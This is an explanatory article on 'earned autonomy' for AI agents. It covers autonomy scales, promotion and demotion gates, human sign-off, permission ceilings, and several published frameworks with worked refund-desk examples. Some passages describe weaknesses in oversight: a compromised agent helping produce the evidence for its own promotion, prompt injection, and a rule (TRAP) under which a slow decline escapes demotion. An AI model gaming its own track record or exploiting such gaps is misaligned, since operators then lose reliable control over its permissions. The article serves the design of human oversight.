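# Earning autonomy: how an AI system's permissions are tied to its measured performance, and how a new system gets its first record

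## What does it mean to make an AI system earn its autonomy?

Earned autonomy means that an organisation lets an AI system do more without human approval only after the system has performed well under tighter limits. These systems are mostly AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as issuing a refund, editing a file or sending an email. At first, people typically check an agent's output before it takes effect. If its results are good enough and a responsible person agrees, the organisation gives it more permissions. If the results get worse, the organisation takes some of them back. "Earn" is shorthand for this process, in which people control the permissions throughout.

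Proposals for earned autonomy appear in different fields. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, for product and engineering teams, recommends human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". In medicine, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that a clinical system start by flagging discrepancies for staff, then make recommendations that staff review, and only then take a limited direct part in the work. OpenAI does not state how much confidence is enough or how to measure it, and the clinical proposal uses phrases such as "sufficient confirmation of reliability" without giving a number. This lack of detail is typical of published schemes, most of which are designs without data on how systems behaved once they had more freedom.

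### Capability, permission and autonomy

Discussions of AI agents often fail to distinguish between capability, permission and autonomy. Capability is what a system can do. Permission is what its operator lets it do. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for what it does. Autonomy is how far the system works without a person's involvement. A refund agent might be able to judge almost any claim correctly, but have permission to handle only small claims and still need a clerk to approve each one.

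*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use and is close to permission in the sense used here. An agent with only a calculator has very little agency but may run all day unsupervised in the background, while an agent with a browser, a file system and a code editor has far more, though its designers may still make it stop for feedback at each step.

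According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, researchers have variously based levels of autonomy on the agent's task performance, the agent's role towards the user, and the user's role towards the agent. A scale based on task performance measures something close to capability, so "level 3 autonomy" can mean different things in different documents.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate two systems at ExxonMobil on two five-step scales, one for what each system can technically do and one for what the company authorises it to do. They compare this with employment, where an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval for it. The capability rating sets an upper limit, and a review of the risks then determines how much of that range the company will permit.

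One of the two systems finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, works out the cause and starts repair jobs. It could do this without step-by-step supervision, but the company requires a supervisor to approve consequential actions because a repair job run without oversight can corrupt downstream data. The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice. Nobody can check its outputs against an independent source of truth, and engineers cannot undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating their framework to future work, so these cases illustrate the distinction but do not test whether the restrictions prevented harm.

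Moving an AI system up a level of autonomy changes its permissions. A run of good results is evidence that the system is capable, but somebody still has to judge whether that evidence justifies the change given the possible harm. An operator can reasonably refuse the change even for a very capable system.

### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them from the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the car industry's levels of driving automation. Between the two, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned the single scale into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent.

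Feng and colleagues base their own scale on the user's role. They explain it with one example, in which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and carries out the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. (Earlier, "operator" meant whoever deploys the system.) At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks, though the user can take over any part of the work. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads both planning and execution and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment, ask for changes or pause the agent, but may not be able to take over the work directly.

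At level 4, the user has an even smaller role, as an approver. The agent involves the user only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because a website requires a password, or when it reaches an action the user marked in advance as needing approval. At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent produces the entire report, and the user can only read its activity logs or press an emergency off-switch.

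Feng and colleagues do not present the higher levels as better. Level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and in their view the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They also warn that at level 4, users who have lost interest may approve actions without looking at them. Such approvals are very weak evidence of good performance.

Others have since used the scale mainly to sort systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set level 2 as the minimum autonomy for the 30 deployed agents it documented. Liu and colleagues group the levels into risk tiers, with levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high.

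### What a gate adds

A scale of this kind describes a system's current level but has no rule for moving it to another. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) noticed the same gap when they reviewed autonomy scales for use in spacecraft. They found that such scales assign roles to people and machines but do not address whether the machine is ready for its role or whether people should trust it. Zheng and colleagues do allow an organisation to "build confidence" and advance a system by a level, or move it back if conditions change, but they set no measured threshold for either step.

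Feng and colleagues come closer. They propose a test, called an assisted evaluation, that ties an agent's level of autonomy to its measured performance. The agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks with no help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user becomes a little more involved each round, first by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. The procedure is only a sketch, however, and it classifies an agent at one moment. It gives an operator no rule for using the results of live work to raise or lower the level later.

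Where no rule exists, people decide intuitively how much to trust an AI system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. None of these users had to state what results justified the change. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising. The figures cover a single product, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been readier to trust it from the start.

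People's feelings about a system can also make them too cautious. Anthropic concludes from the same research that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, though Anthropic sells the product it is judging. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system, from trustworthiness, the system's real competence given the authority it holds and the consequences of its actions. In these terms, people err when they trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants.

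A gate is a set of conditions, written down in advance, that a system must meet before it moves up a level. It is meant to tie trust to evidence of trustworthiness. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) contains a rule that moves a simulated agent among six levels of authority according to a score for trust, stability and risk. The levels in that simulation carry no concrete permissions. A working scheme also needs a list of what each level permits, which whoever deploys the agent would have to supply. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) adds the requirement that a human authority explicitly approve and document any increase in autonomy.

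### An invented example: the refund desk

A hypothetical firm receives 40 refund requests a week and deploys a customer-service agent to help with them. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent may draft replies to a quarter of the requests, or 10 a week, and a staff member decides what to send. Staff grade half of the drafts against stated criteria and note whether each needed correction, so the firm collects 5 graded results a week. The table applies the basic terms of earned autonomy to this firm.

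| Term | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or organisation that deploys the AI system and answers for what it does | The firm |
| Autonomy level | A named set of actions the system may take, with the human approval each requires | At the lowest level, the agent drafts replies to a quarter of requests and a person sends them |
| Record | The graded results on which a promotion decision rests | The drafts that staff have graded |
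| Window | The most recent set of graded results that a gate takes into account | For example, the last 20 graded drafts |
| Correction rate | The share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct | 2 corrected drafts out of 20 make 10% |
| Trust level | The standing a system has earned from its record, which decides its autonomy level | An agent with no graded drafts has the lowest standing |
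| Gate | The conditions a system must meet before it moves up a level | For example, a full window and a correction rate below a stated figure |
| Promotion and demotion | A move to a higher or a lower autonomy level | The agent starts to send some replies itself, or loses that right |
| Sign-off | A recorded human decision to allow a promotion | The head of customer service approves the move in writing |
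| Ceiling | The highest autonomy level that the operator allows for a kind of action, however good the record | A person always approves refunds above a set amount |
| Task battery | A fixed set of tasks, chosen in advance and graded by stated criteria, that people run on the system to build a record | A set of past refund requests with agreed answers |
| Shadow mode | The system proposes actions on live cases; people grade the proposals but do not carry them out | The agent proposes a decision while staff settle the request on their own |

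An agent's trust level and autonomy level usually rise and fall together, but a firm can limit autonomy even when trust is high. An agent with an excellent record on refunds may have the firm's highest trust level and still need a person's approval for a very large payment.

The firm's difficulty is that it gets few graded results. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), on the automation of cloud networks, advises teams to begin with frequent, simple incidents, which provide enough data early on and in which mistakes do little damage. This firm's refund requests may be simple, but they are infrequent, and the limits on the agent reduce 40 requests to 5 graded results. A window of 20 drafts therefore takes four weeks to fill, and a window of 100 takes twenty weeks.

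The cold-start problem is that a system at the lowest autonomy level produces too little evidence to earn the next level, where it would produce more.

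## How are promotions and demotions decided?

The refund desk's gate required a full window and a correction rate below a stated figure. Published schemes add other conditions, such as improvement over time, a minimum number of completed actions or a minimum number of weeks. They also state what makes a system lose a level, which usually takes far less than gaining one. Almost all the thresholds in these schemes were chosen by judgement, and the few tests of such rules come from simulations.

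### A correction rate for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns how one professional works and gains autonomy one skill at a time. Each skill is in one of four states. At Pre-L0, the agent observes people's conversations and produces nothing. At L0, it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At L1, its outputs are meant for real use, but a person must approve each one before it has any outside effect. At L2, the agent carries out the skill by itself under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

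The move from Pre-L0 to L0 needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation, since the agent has produced nothing to grade. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the number of corrected outputs divided by all outputs in the window. The windows used for promotion do not overlap, so each output belongs to only one of them. A skill moves up a level when it meets all of these conditions:

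- C1, net improvement: the correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2, low residual correction: the current rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- Q1, the scorer gate: a set proportion of the outputs in the window reach a minimum score from an automatic quality scorer. This condition applies only if the firm has a validated scorer.
- H_auth, the authorisation term: a person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

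Suppose the refund desk uses windows of 20 drafts and a limit of 10%. Staff correct 6 drafts in the first window, then 5, 3 and 2, which gives rates of 30%, 25%, 15% and 10%. After the fourth window, C1 holds because 10% is lower than 30%, and C2 holds because 10% is at the limit. The desk has no scorer, so the head of customer service may now authorise or refuse the promotion. At 5 graded drafts a week, the four windows take 16 weeks to fill.

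The window size and the limit in this example are invented. Weber and Taneja specify the three-window gap but give no figures for the size of a window, the limit on corrections or the proportion of outputs that must satisfy the scorer, so a firm would have to choose these.

Read literally, C1 also holds back a system that was good from the start, because it requires a strictly lower correction rate in the later window than in the earlier one. An agent that needed no corrections in either window fails the condition, since its rate cannot drop below zero. An agent that stays at a steady 2% passes only when chance makes the later window look slightly better. A firm that adopted the rule would need an exception for such cases.

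A skill drops back automatically, without waiting for a person's decision, when its correction rate rises above a demotion limit or when a measure of how unfamiliar the agent's inputs are exceeds a maximum. Because the correction limit applies to a rate, a single ordinary error does not demote the skill. To return, the skill must pass the whole gate again and receive a new authorisation.

An agent's correction rate can rise because the agent has become worse, because the professional has changed how they work, or because the firm has changed its grading criteria. Weber and Taneja recommend that the firm collect new examples if the professional's methods have changed, and revise the scoring and recalculate old results if the criteria have changed. However, a rate above the demotion limit triggers an automatic demotion whatever the cause, so a firm could demote an agent for correctly following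 outdated instructions.

Their pilot measured the quality of a model's answers to between 40 and 60 prompts in each condition, with a second language model as the judge. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 once the agent had material that captured the professional's methods. The pilot reports no confidence intervals, and it did not test any of the promotion or demotion rules.

### A ladder with published thresholds

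AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* gives a number for every step. AIP is a control system for agents that work on Kubernetes, which is software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. Its documentation describes an agent that detects when a cluster is short of capacity and proposes raising the limit on the number of machines, for example from 10 to 20.

| Level | What happens to the agent's request | Minimum accuracy | Minimum completed actions |
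|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Staff grade it, and nobody carries it out | None | None |
| Advisor | A person approves or denies it | 0.70 | 0 |
| Supervised | A person approves or denies it | 0.85 | 20 |
| Trusted | Software approves it if it meets the safety policy | 0.92 | 50 |
| Autonomous | Software approves it if it meets the safety policy | 0.97 | 100 |

These are default settings, which the cluster's administrator can change. Accuracy covers the 50 most recent verdicts, and a partly correct diagnosis counts as half:

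accuracy = (correct + 0.5 × partly correct) ÷ reviewed

If nobody grades an Observer's request within seven days, the request expires and does not count either way.

An agent receives the highest level at which it meets the minimums for both accuracy and completed actions. An agent with an accuracy of 0.95 but only 10 completed actions is an Advisor. The software changes levels without human sign-off, so people control promotion mainly through the thresholds they set beforehand and the verdicts they give.

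There are five levels but only three ways of handling a request. A person decides each request at the Advisor and Supervised levels, and software decides at Trusted and Autonomous. The difference within each pair matters when an administrator sets a minimum level for a resource, such as a configuration file. If that minimum is Supervised, an Advisor cannot change the file even with a person's approval.

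AIP also separates approving an action from grading the agent's reasoning. An on-call engineer may approve extra capacity because the shortage is real, even though the agent has misunderstood the cause. A colleague can grade the diagnosis later, and only that grade affects the agent's measured accuracy.

In the documented example, staff grade the new agent's first 10 requests over two weeks. They mark 7 correct, 2 partly correct and 1 incorrect. Each partly correct request counts as half, so the accuracy is (7 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.80, and the agent becomes an Advisor.

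This example relies on a minimum of ten verdicts, but the policy printed beside it includes no minimum, and AIP's *Trust Gate*, the guide for operators, lists no setting for one. Under the printed policy, the agent would have become an Advisor after its first verdict, which was correct and gave it an accuracy of 1.0. Unless the software applies a hidden minimum, an operator who copies the policy gets a much weaker gate than the one in the example.

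Demotion depends on accuracy alone. An agent loses its level when its recent accuracy falls more than 0.02 below that level's minimum. An agent that enters Trusted with 46 correct verdicts out of 50 therefore stays there if its count drops to 45, but is demoted if it drops to 44.

The documentation's example of a demotion breaks this rule. In the eighth month, an update to the agent's model reduces its recent accuracy from 0.93 to 0.82, and the agent drops from Trusted to Supervised. The documentation compares 0.82 with 0.83, the demotion point for Supervised. But the demotion point for Trusted is 0.90, so the agent should have lost that level earlier in the decline. It should also have dropped to Advisor, because 0.82 is below the demotion point for Supervised and Advisor is the highest level whose minimum it meets.

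The mistake has little effect here because a person decides on every request at both levels, but it would matter for a resource with a minimum level of Supervised. The example does show why a recent window is useful. The agent's accuracy over its whole history was still 0.91, so a rule based on the full record would have left it at Trusted.

### Scores, waiting times and security checks

An accuracy figure omits other things an operator may care about, such as whether an agent uses only its permitted tools. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, combines five measures of an agent's last 50 actions into a score from 0 to 100. The weights are 25% for accuracy, 20% each for safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% for efficiency.

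Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, whatever its results in testing, and can only read and list information there. The higher tiers start at scores of 41, 71 and 91. To enter one, an agent must stay at least five points above that tier's starting score for the whole window. For example, an agent needs a score of 76 to enter the Trusted tier, but once there it keeps its place until its score falls below 71.

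A weighted score can hide a serious weakness. An agent with a safety score of zero and perfect marks for everything else would score 80, within the Trusted range. AWS therefore sets a separate floor for safety and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it. Another rule caps the safety score according to how often people reject the agent's proposals. A rejection rate of 30% caps it at 70, but an agent with perfect marks elsewhere would still score 94, within the top tier's range. The value of the floor is therefore one of the most important settings in the design, but the article does not give it.

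The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts more weight on time and formal checks in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). The framework names its four levels after jobs. An Intern may only observe and report, a Junior recommends actions that a person must approve, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal works autonomously within an approved domain.

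An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so it needs at least 14 weeks to become a Principal. Promotion to Senior requires accuracy above 95%, and promotion to Principal requires accuracy above 99%. The agent must also pass security checks that become stricter at each level, demonstrate value to the business and have no critical incidents. Its technical and business owners must approve every promotion. The security team must also approve promotions to Senior and Principal, and a risk committee must approve promotions to Principal.

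The framework sets a number of weeks but no number of results. Over four weeks the refund desk collects 20 graded drafts, so a single rejection would leave the agent at exactly 95%, which is not enough. A busy agent could make thousands of recommendations in the same period and still pass with dozens rejected. For a Junior, the measure is the share of recommendations that people accept, and AIP excludes that kind of approval from its accuracy figure.

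The Cloud Security Alliance describes one use of its framework, by an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team kept an agent read-only for two weeks, then let it propose repairs for staff to approve or reject. Staff approved more than 95% of the proposals without changes. The account ends before the agent takes any action without approval, so it offers no evidence about the higher levels. The Cloud Security Alliance has since made the framework part of a larger design in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a paper released for open peer review.

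| | Weber and Taneja | AIP | AWS | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has a level | Each skill | The whole agent | The whole agent | The whole agent |
| Number of levels | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Evidence for promotion | A low and falling correction rate, plus quality scores where a scorer exists | Accuracy over 50 verdicts and a number of completed actions | A weighted score over 50 actions | 2, 4 and 8 weeks at successive levels, accuracy above 95% and then 99%, security checks, business value and no critical incidents |
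| Who or what decides on promotion | A person, once the evidence meets the conditions | Software | Software | Named owners and teams |
| What triggers demotion | A correction rate above a limit, or unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy more than 0.02 below the level's minimum | A score below the tier's range, safety below its floor, or a detected injection attack | Any significant incident, for a Principal |

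### Why levels attach to skills

Of the four schemes in the table, only the Digital Apprentice gives each skill its own level. Outside the table, *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share their work with AI, similarly assigns a level to each type of task. *Soei* (2026), which concerns coding agents, grants autonomy for a class of tasks.

The main reason is that an average can hide a weak skill. Suppose an agent changes customers' addresses and decides on refunds. In its last 50 verdicts, it got all 44 address changes right but only 2 of 6 refund decisions. Its overall accuracy is 46 out of 50, or 0.92, which meets the accuracy minimum for AIP's Trusted level. A firm that relied on this figure would let the agent issue refunds unsupervised, even though it got two thirds of its refund decisions wrong.

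Under Bara's rules, a system that has never done a particular type of task counts as unproven at it, however capable it is in general. In an invented example of these rules, an AI system writes unit tests, which are small automatic checks of code, and a software team examines only a sample of them. The team reviews all of the system's interface code, lets it only assist with a script that moves live data, and keeps it out of the security review.

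AIP gives each agent a single level. According to its documentation, an agent that is 90% accurate at diagnosing capacity shortages is equally accurate on a test cluster and a live one, so the administrator should vary the limits on each resource rather than the agent's level. That is reasonable for an agent with one job, at least if the two clusters have similar problems, but it does not help with an agent that does several different jobs. AIP's requests can already include a label for the type of problem, and the documentation mentions separate accuracy figures for each type as a future feature.

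Separate levels slow decisions because each skill needs its own record. If the refund desk divided its drafts equally between damaged goods and late deliveries, each skill would gain only two or three graded results a week. A firm that defines skills too narrowly may wait months to fill a window, but defining them too broadly may hide a weakness.

Even within one skill, a change can widen some permissions and narrow others, so it is neither a move up nor a move down. For example, the refund desk might let its agent approve larger refunds but exclude new customers. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) calls the sets of permissions before and after such a change incomparable. A numbered ladder cannot represent the change, so an operator who uses one has to decide which of the wider permissions need a promotion.

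### Ceilings that a good record does not raise

AIP lets the administrator set a ceiling for each resource. When an agent makes a request, the software applies the level the agent has earned or the resource's ceiling, whichever is lower. In the documented example, the agent reaches Trusted after six months, with an accuracy of 0.93 and 55 completed actions. But the ceiling for changes to the cluster's capacity is Supervised, so a person still approves each change.

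Bara ties the limit to the consequences of an error. If a mistake could cause serious legal, financial or physical harm, a person reviews all of the system's output before delivery, even when the system has a mature record on well-defined work that is easy to check. If such high-stakes work is poorly defined or its output is hard to check, the team does not use AI for it.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a scheme which rewards performance must also have "a bound that no performance can move". Their first reason is that competence and security are different properties, so a long run of correct work does not show that an agent will resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Their second is that test results and task histories often come from the same session that would gain authority, so a compromised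 agent could help produce the evidence for its own promotion.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user sets a ceiling when first granting permissions. The agent's active permissions are whatever the system proposes for it, minus anything outside that ceiling. The system may reduce permissions at any time, but may restore or extend them within the ceiling only on specified evidence. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that under these rules no protected action goes beyond what users have allowed, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every such action and correctly identifies its effects. The proof does not show that the permitted actions are wise, or that any real monitor meets those conditions.

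The AIP example is less strict. After reviewing six months of history, the administrator raises the ceiling to Trusted, and the agent can then propose changes without a person's approval. This is compatible with the formal model, since a person, not the software, made the decision. But the security objection still applies to the administrator's reasoning, because six months of accurate diagnoses are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to an attack. The administrator keeps one limit, which excludes the cluster's most sensitive configuration file whatever the agent's level.

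### Why demotion is usually faster than promotion

Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a system's first promotion, five more before the second and eight more before the third. With two-week cycles, reaching the top level would take at least 32 weeks. A system can lose a level immediately after one critical error, after two consecutive cycles with too many errors, or when the team no longer has enough people to check its work. Any team member can trigger the demotion without formal approval. Bara argues that organisations under pressure to deliver tend to keep delegating more, and that slow promotion and easy demotion counteract this. The cycle counts are estimates, and Bara leaves field evaluation to future work.

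If the refund desk demotes a good agent, staff spend some extra hours on approvals, but if it leaves a bad agent in place, customers receive wrong refunds and the firm may not get the money back. One serious error can also be enough to show that a system is unfit for a level, while it takes more than one success to show that it is fit.

For these reasons, most schemes let software demote a system without waiting for a person, though Sato has people decide both reductions and increases in authority. Some designs use human intervention as a signal for demotion. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, repeated overrides by staff trigger an automatic review and possibly a demotion.

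Fast demotion can make a system move repeatedly between two levels when its results are close to a threshold. The gap between the entry and exit scores at AWS and the 0.02 margin at AIP both reduce this. AIP's software also does not demote an agent for 24 hours after a promotion. This grace period prevents one or two poor results from immediately reversing the promotion, but it also protects an agent that starts to fail as soon as it has more freedom. An operator who uses such a period needs another way to stop the agent during that time.

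A smaller response is sometimes enough. In the software team that Bara describes, someone finds a faulty unit test outside the sample the team had checked. The team keeps the system at its level but starts checking 25% of the tests instead of 15%. This takes some staff time, but it also gives the team more evidence about whether the error was isolated.

#### Actions already under way

Even an immediate demotion may not cancel earlier approvals. If an agent is demoted while one of its requests is in progress, AIP allows that request to finish under the old permissions.

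Shajari proposes a stricter method, in which the system numbers each version of an agent's permissions and checks the number again just before an action takes effect. Suppose a trading agent places an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. The system then rejects the order, which must be authorised again. Shajari tested this in one field, with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can reject outdated orders in those scenarios, but they do not establish how much harm the method would prevent elsewhere.

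#### Changes that come before any error

In AIP's demotion example, the agent's model changed first, and the software demoted the agent only after enough bad verdicts had accumulated. Other designs respond to the change itself. Under Zhang and Zhang's rules, each grant of permissions lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, such as a new memory or a different model. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

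AWS tests every new version of an agent's prompt, settings or tools before release, and blocks a version if the agent uses a tool without authorisation even once in an adversarial test. *Soei* reruns regression tests, which check whether what used to work still does, and automatically demotes the agent if a measure crosses its threshold.

An agent can also be demoted without having performed badly, because its surroundings have changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed normal market volatility. In a severe disruption, the earlier results no longer apply, so the system might require human approval for trades even though the agent has not changed. The system can restore the agent's authority when there is valid evidence again.

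### How a slow decline can escape demotion

A rule that reacts quickly to a sudden failure can miss a gradual one. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* measures this for its six-level rule, called TRAP, which calculates a readiness score at regular intervals:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Trust, stability and risk are numbers between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 mark the boundaries between the levels, which are numbered 0 to 5. At each interval, TRAP applies the first of these steps whose condition holds:

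1. If readiness has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, authority falls immediately to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already lower.
2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level's range, the interval counts towards a promotion. After three such intervals in a row, authority rises by one level.
3. In all other cases authority stays the same, and the count towards promotion returns to zero.

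The researchers compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which raises or lowers authority only after three consecutive readings beyond a boundary. They ran both on the same 100 artificial traces, each a sequence of trust, stability and risk values over 100 intervals. Conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60.

When the decline was sudden, TRAP reduced authority in the same interval, and the symmetric rule did so two intervals later. TRAP also restored some authority sooner, taking its first upward step an average of 10.72 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule. The difference came from about a third of the traces, and on most of the others the two rules first raised authority at the same time. A drawback of TRAP's speed was that, on average, 55.5% of its promotions after recovery began took place while trust was still below 0.60,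 compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

The researchers then spread a decline of the same size over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the agent spent with excess authority, meaning a higher level than its readiness score supported.

| Length of the decline | Excess authority under TRAP | Excess authority under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
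| Sudden | 0.81 of 20 intervals | 9.79 of 20 intervals |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 |

This is because only TRAP's first step can lower an agent's authority, and that step depends on how far readiness fell in a single interval. For example, an agent with a readiness of 0.52 is at level 3. If its readiness falls by 0.30 at once, to 0.22, TRAP moves it to level 1. If its readiness instead falls by 0.03 in each of ten intervals, it also ends at 0.22, but no single drop exceeds 0.10, so the third step applies every time and the agent stays at level 3.

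In the simulation, TRAP lowered authority during a gradual decline on only 4 of the 100 traces. All 4 were with the five-interval version, and TRAP acted because they still contained one drop of more than 0.10. The figure for the longest decline is lower because readiness took longer to fall below the level that the agent already had, not because TRAP reacted better.

The researchers suggest, but have not tested, a second trigger that would lower authority whenever readiness stays too low, however slowly it fell. All the results come from artificial data with no real agent, and the rule's thresholds are design choices. But the explanation for the missed declines follows from the rule itself, so it does not depend on those data.

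The Digital Apprentice, AIP and AWS all compare current results with a fixed limit, so a slow decline would eventually trigger a demotion under their rules. The delay depends on the window. Suppose an agent at AIP's Trusted level has 47 correct verdicts out of 50 and then starts getting one in five wrong. It loses its level when the window contains only 44 correct verdicts, which would take about 20 new verdicts on average. At the refund desk's rate of 5 a week, the agent would keep its permissions for roughly four weeks after its work got worse.

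## What does human sign-off add?

A sign-off adds a human decision at the moment of promotion, on top of the thresholds that people chose beforehand. Its value depends on what the person knows then and how carefully they review the promotion.

### Where the human decision can sit

Suppose the refund desk's agent lowers its correction rate to 10%, the threshold for promotion. If the firm requires sign-off on every promotion, as Weber and Taneja do, the head of customer service now reviews the record and accepts or refuses. If the head approves only a ceiling in advance, as in Zhang and Zhang's approach, software can promote the agent at once, as long as the new level is within that ceiling. If the head decides only on thresholds, as in the AWS design, the last human decision was to set the threshold at 10%, perhaps months before.

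A person who decides at the time of promotion can use facts that the record lacks. For example, the firm may be about to launch a product that the agent has never handled, or half the staff who would catch its mistakes may be on holiday. Neither a threshold set earlier nor a ceiling on the agent's permissions accounts for such facts, but a ceiling limits the damage because a person has agreed in advance to everything below it.

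Sign-off on every promotion also takes more of people's time. A firm with 10 agents, each with five skills and three promotions to earn per skill, would have to make 150 decisions, whereas one set of thresholds could cover them all. A manager who receives more requests is likely to give each one less attention.

### The Progressive Trust draft

Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, describes in detail how software could prepare a promotion for a person to decide on. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. It expires in March 2027 unless Sato replaces it. It contains no results from real agents, and the values in its worked example are illustrative.

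Sato complains that an agent with 200 successful sessions typically holds the same credentials as one installed yesterday. In the proposed design, enforcement software sits between the agent and the systems it acts on. Before each action, the agent reports its confidence that the action is correct. The software then permits the action, denies it or refers it to a person, and writes the outcome to a signed log that the agent cannot alter. Five scores, each between 0 and 1, come entirely from this log.

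| Score | Question | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Does the agent know what it does not know? | High confidence in actions that the software permits | High confidence in actions that the software denies |
| Judgement | Does it ask for help at the right moments? | Requests for help that lead a person to stop, redirect or approve an action | Requests about trivial matters, or repeated uncertainty without a request |
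| Effectiveness | Does it finish what it starts? | Sessions that reach their stated goal | Sessions that end early, above all after a policy violation |
| Precision | Does it avoid decisions that it later reverses? | Few actions that undo earlier ones | Frequent reversals, with a score of zero once they reach 5% of actions |
| Adaptability | Does it adjust when the software refuses? | A revised request that succeeds in the same session | The same refused request, repeated without changes |

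None of these scores depends on a person grading the finished work. Suppose the refund agent confidently pays a customer who is not owed a refund. If the firm's policy allows payments of that size, the software permits the action and the self-assessment score rises. The session reaches its goal, so effectiveness rises too. If nobody notices the mistake, nobody reverses it, and precision stays high. A correction rate is cruder, but it at least requires someone to look at the output.

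#### From scores to a recommendation

The operator sets a threshold for each score. The software recommends a promotion when all of these conditions hold:

- Every score is at or above its threshold.
- Every score covers at least 20 sessions.
- No score is declining.
- The log shows no strongly negative event in the past 30 days, such as a session that ended in a policy violation.

The recommendation proposes moving the agent one level on a three-level scale. It lists the agent's scores, their trends and the thresholds the agent has met, and gives a reason in plain language. A person must approve it with a digital signature and then issue the agent new credentials. Operators cannot switch this requirement off, and software that promotes an agent without human approval does not conform to the design.

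Sato illustrates the process with a travel-booking agent. After 10 sessions, its weighted average score is 0.79, but the software makes no recommendation because that is too few sessions. After 30 sessions, the average is 0.87, the software recommends moving the agent from level 2 to level 3, and the person in charge agrees.

Some of the evidence in this example is weaker than the scores suggest. The agent's judgement score of 0.88 rests on only three requests for help, so a minimum of 20 sessions does not guarantee 20 relevant events. The precision score also disagrees with Sato's own formula:

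precision = 1 − (reversal rate ÷ 0.05), with a minimum of 0

In the first 10 sessions the agent reverses one of its 47 actions, a rate of about 2.1%. The formula gives a precision of about 0.57, not the 0.90 shown in the example. Someone who relied on the higher figure would think the agent much steadier than the formula implies.

Scores also drift back towards their starting values when an agent is idle, closing half the gap in 30 to 60 days, depending on the score. In the example, 45 days without work reduce the agent's average from 0.87 to 0.71. The agent keeps its level, because a lower score can only trigger a recommendation to reduce its authority.

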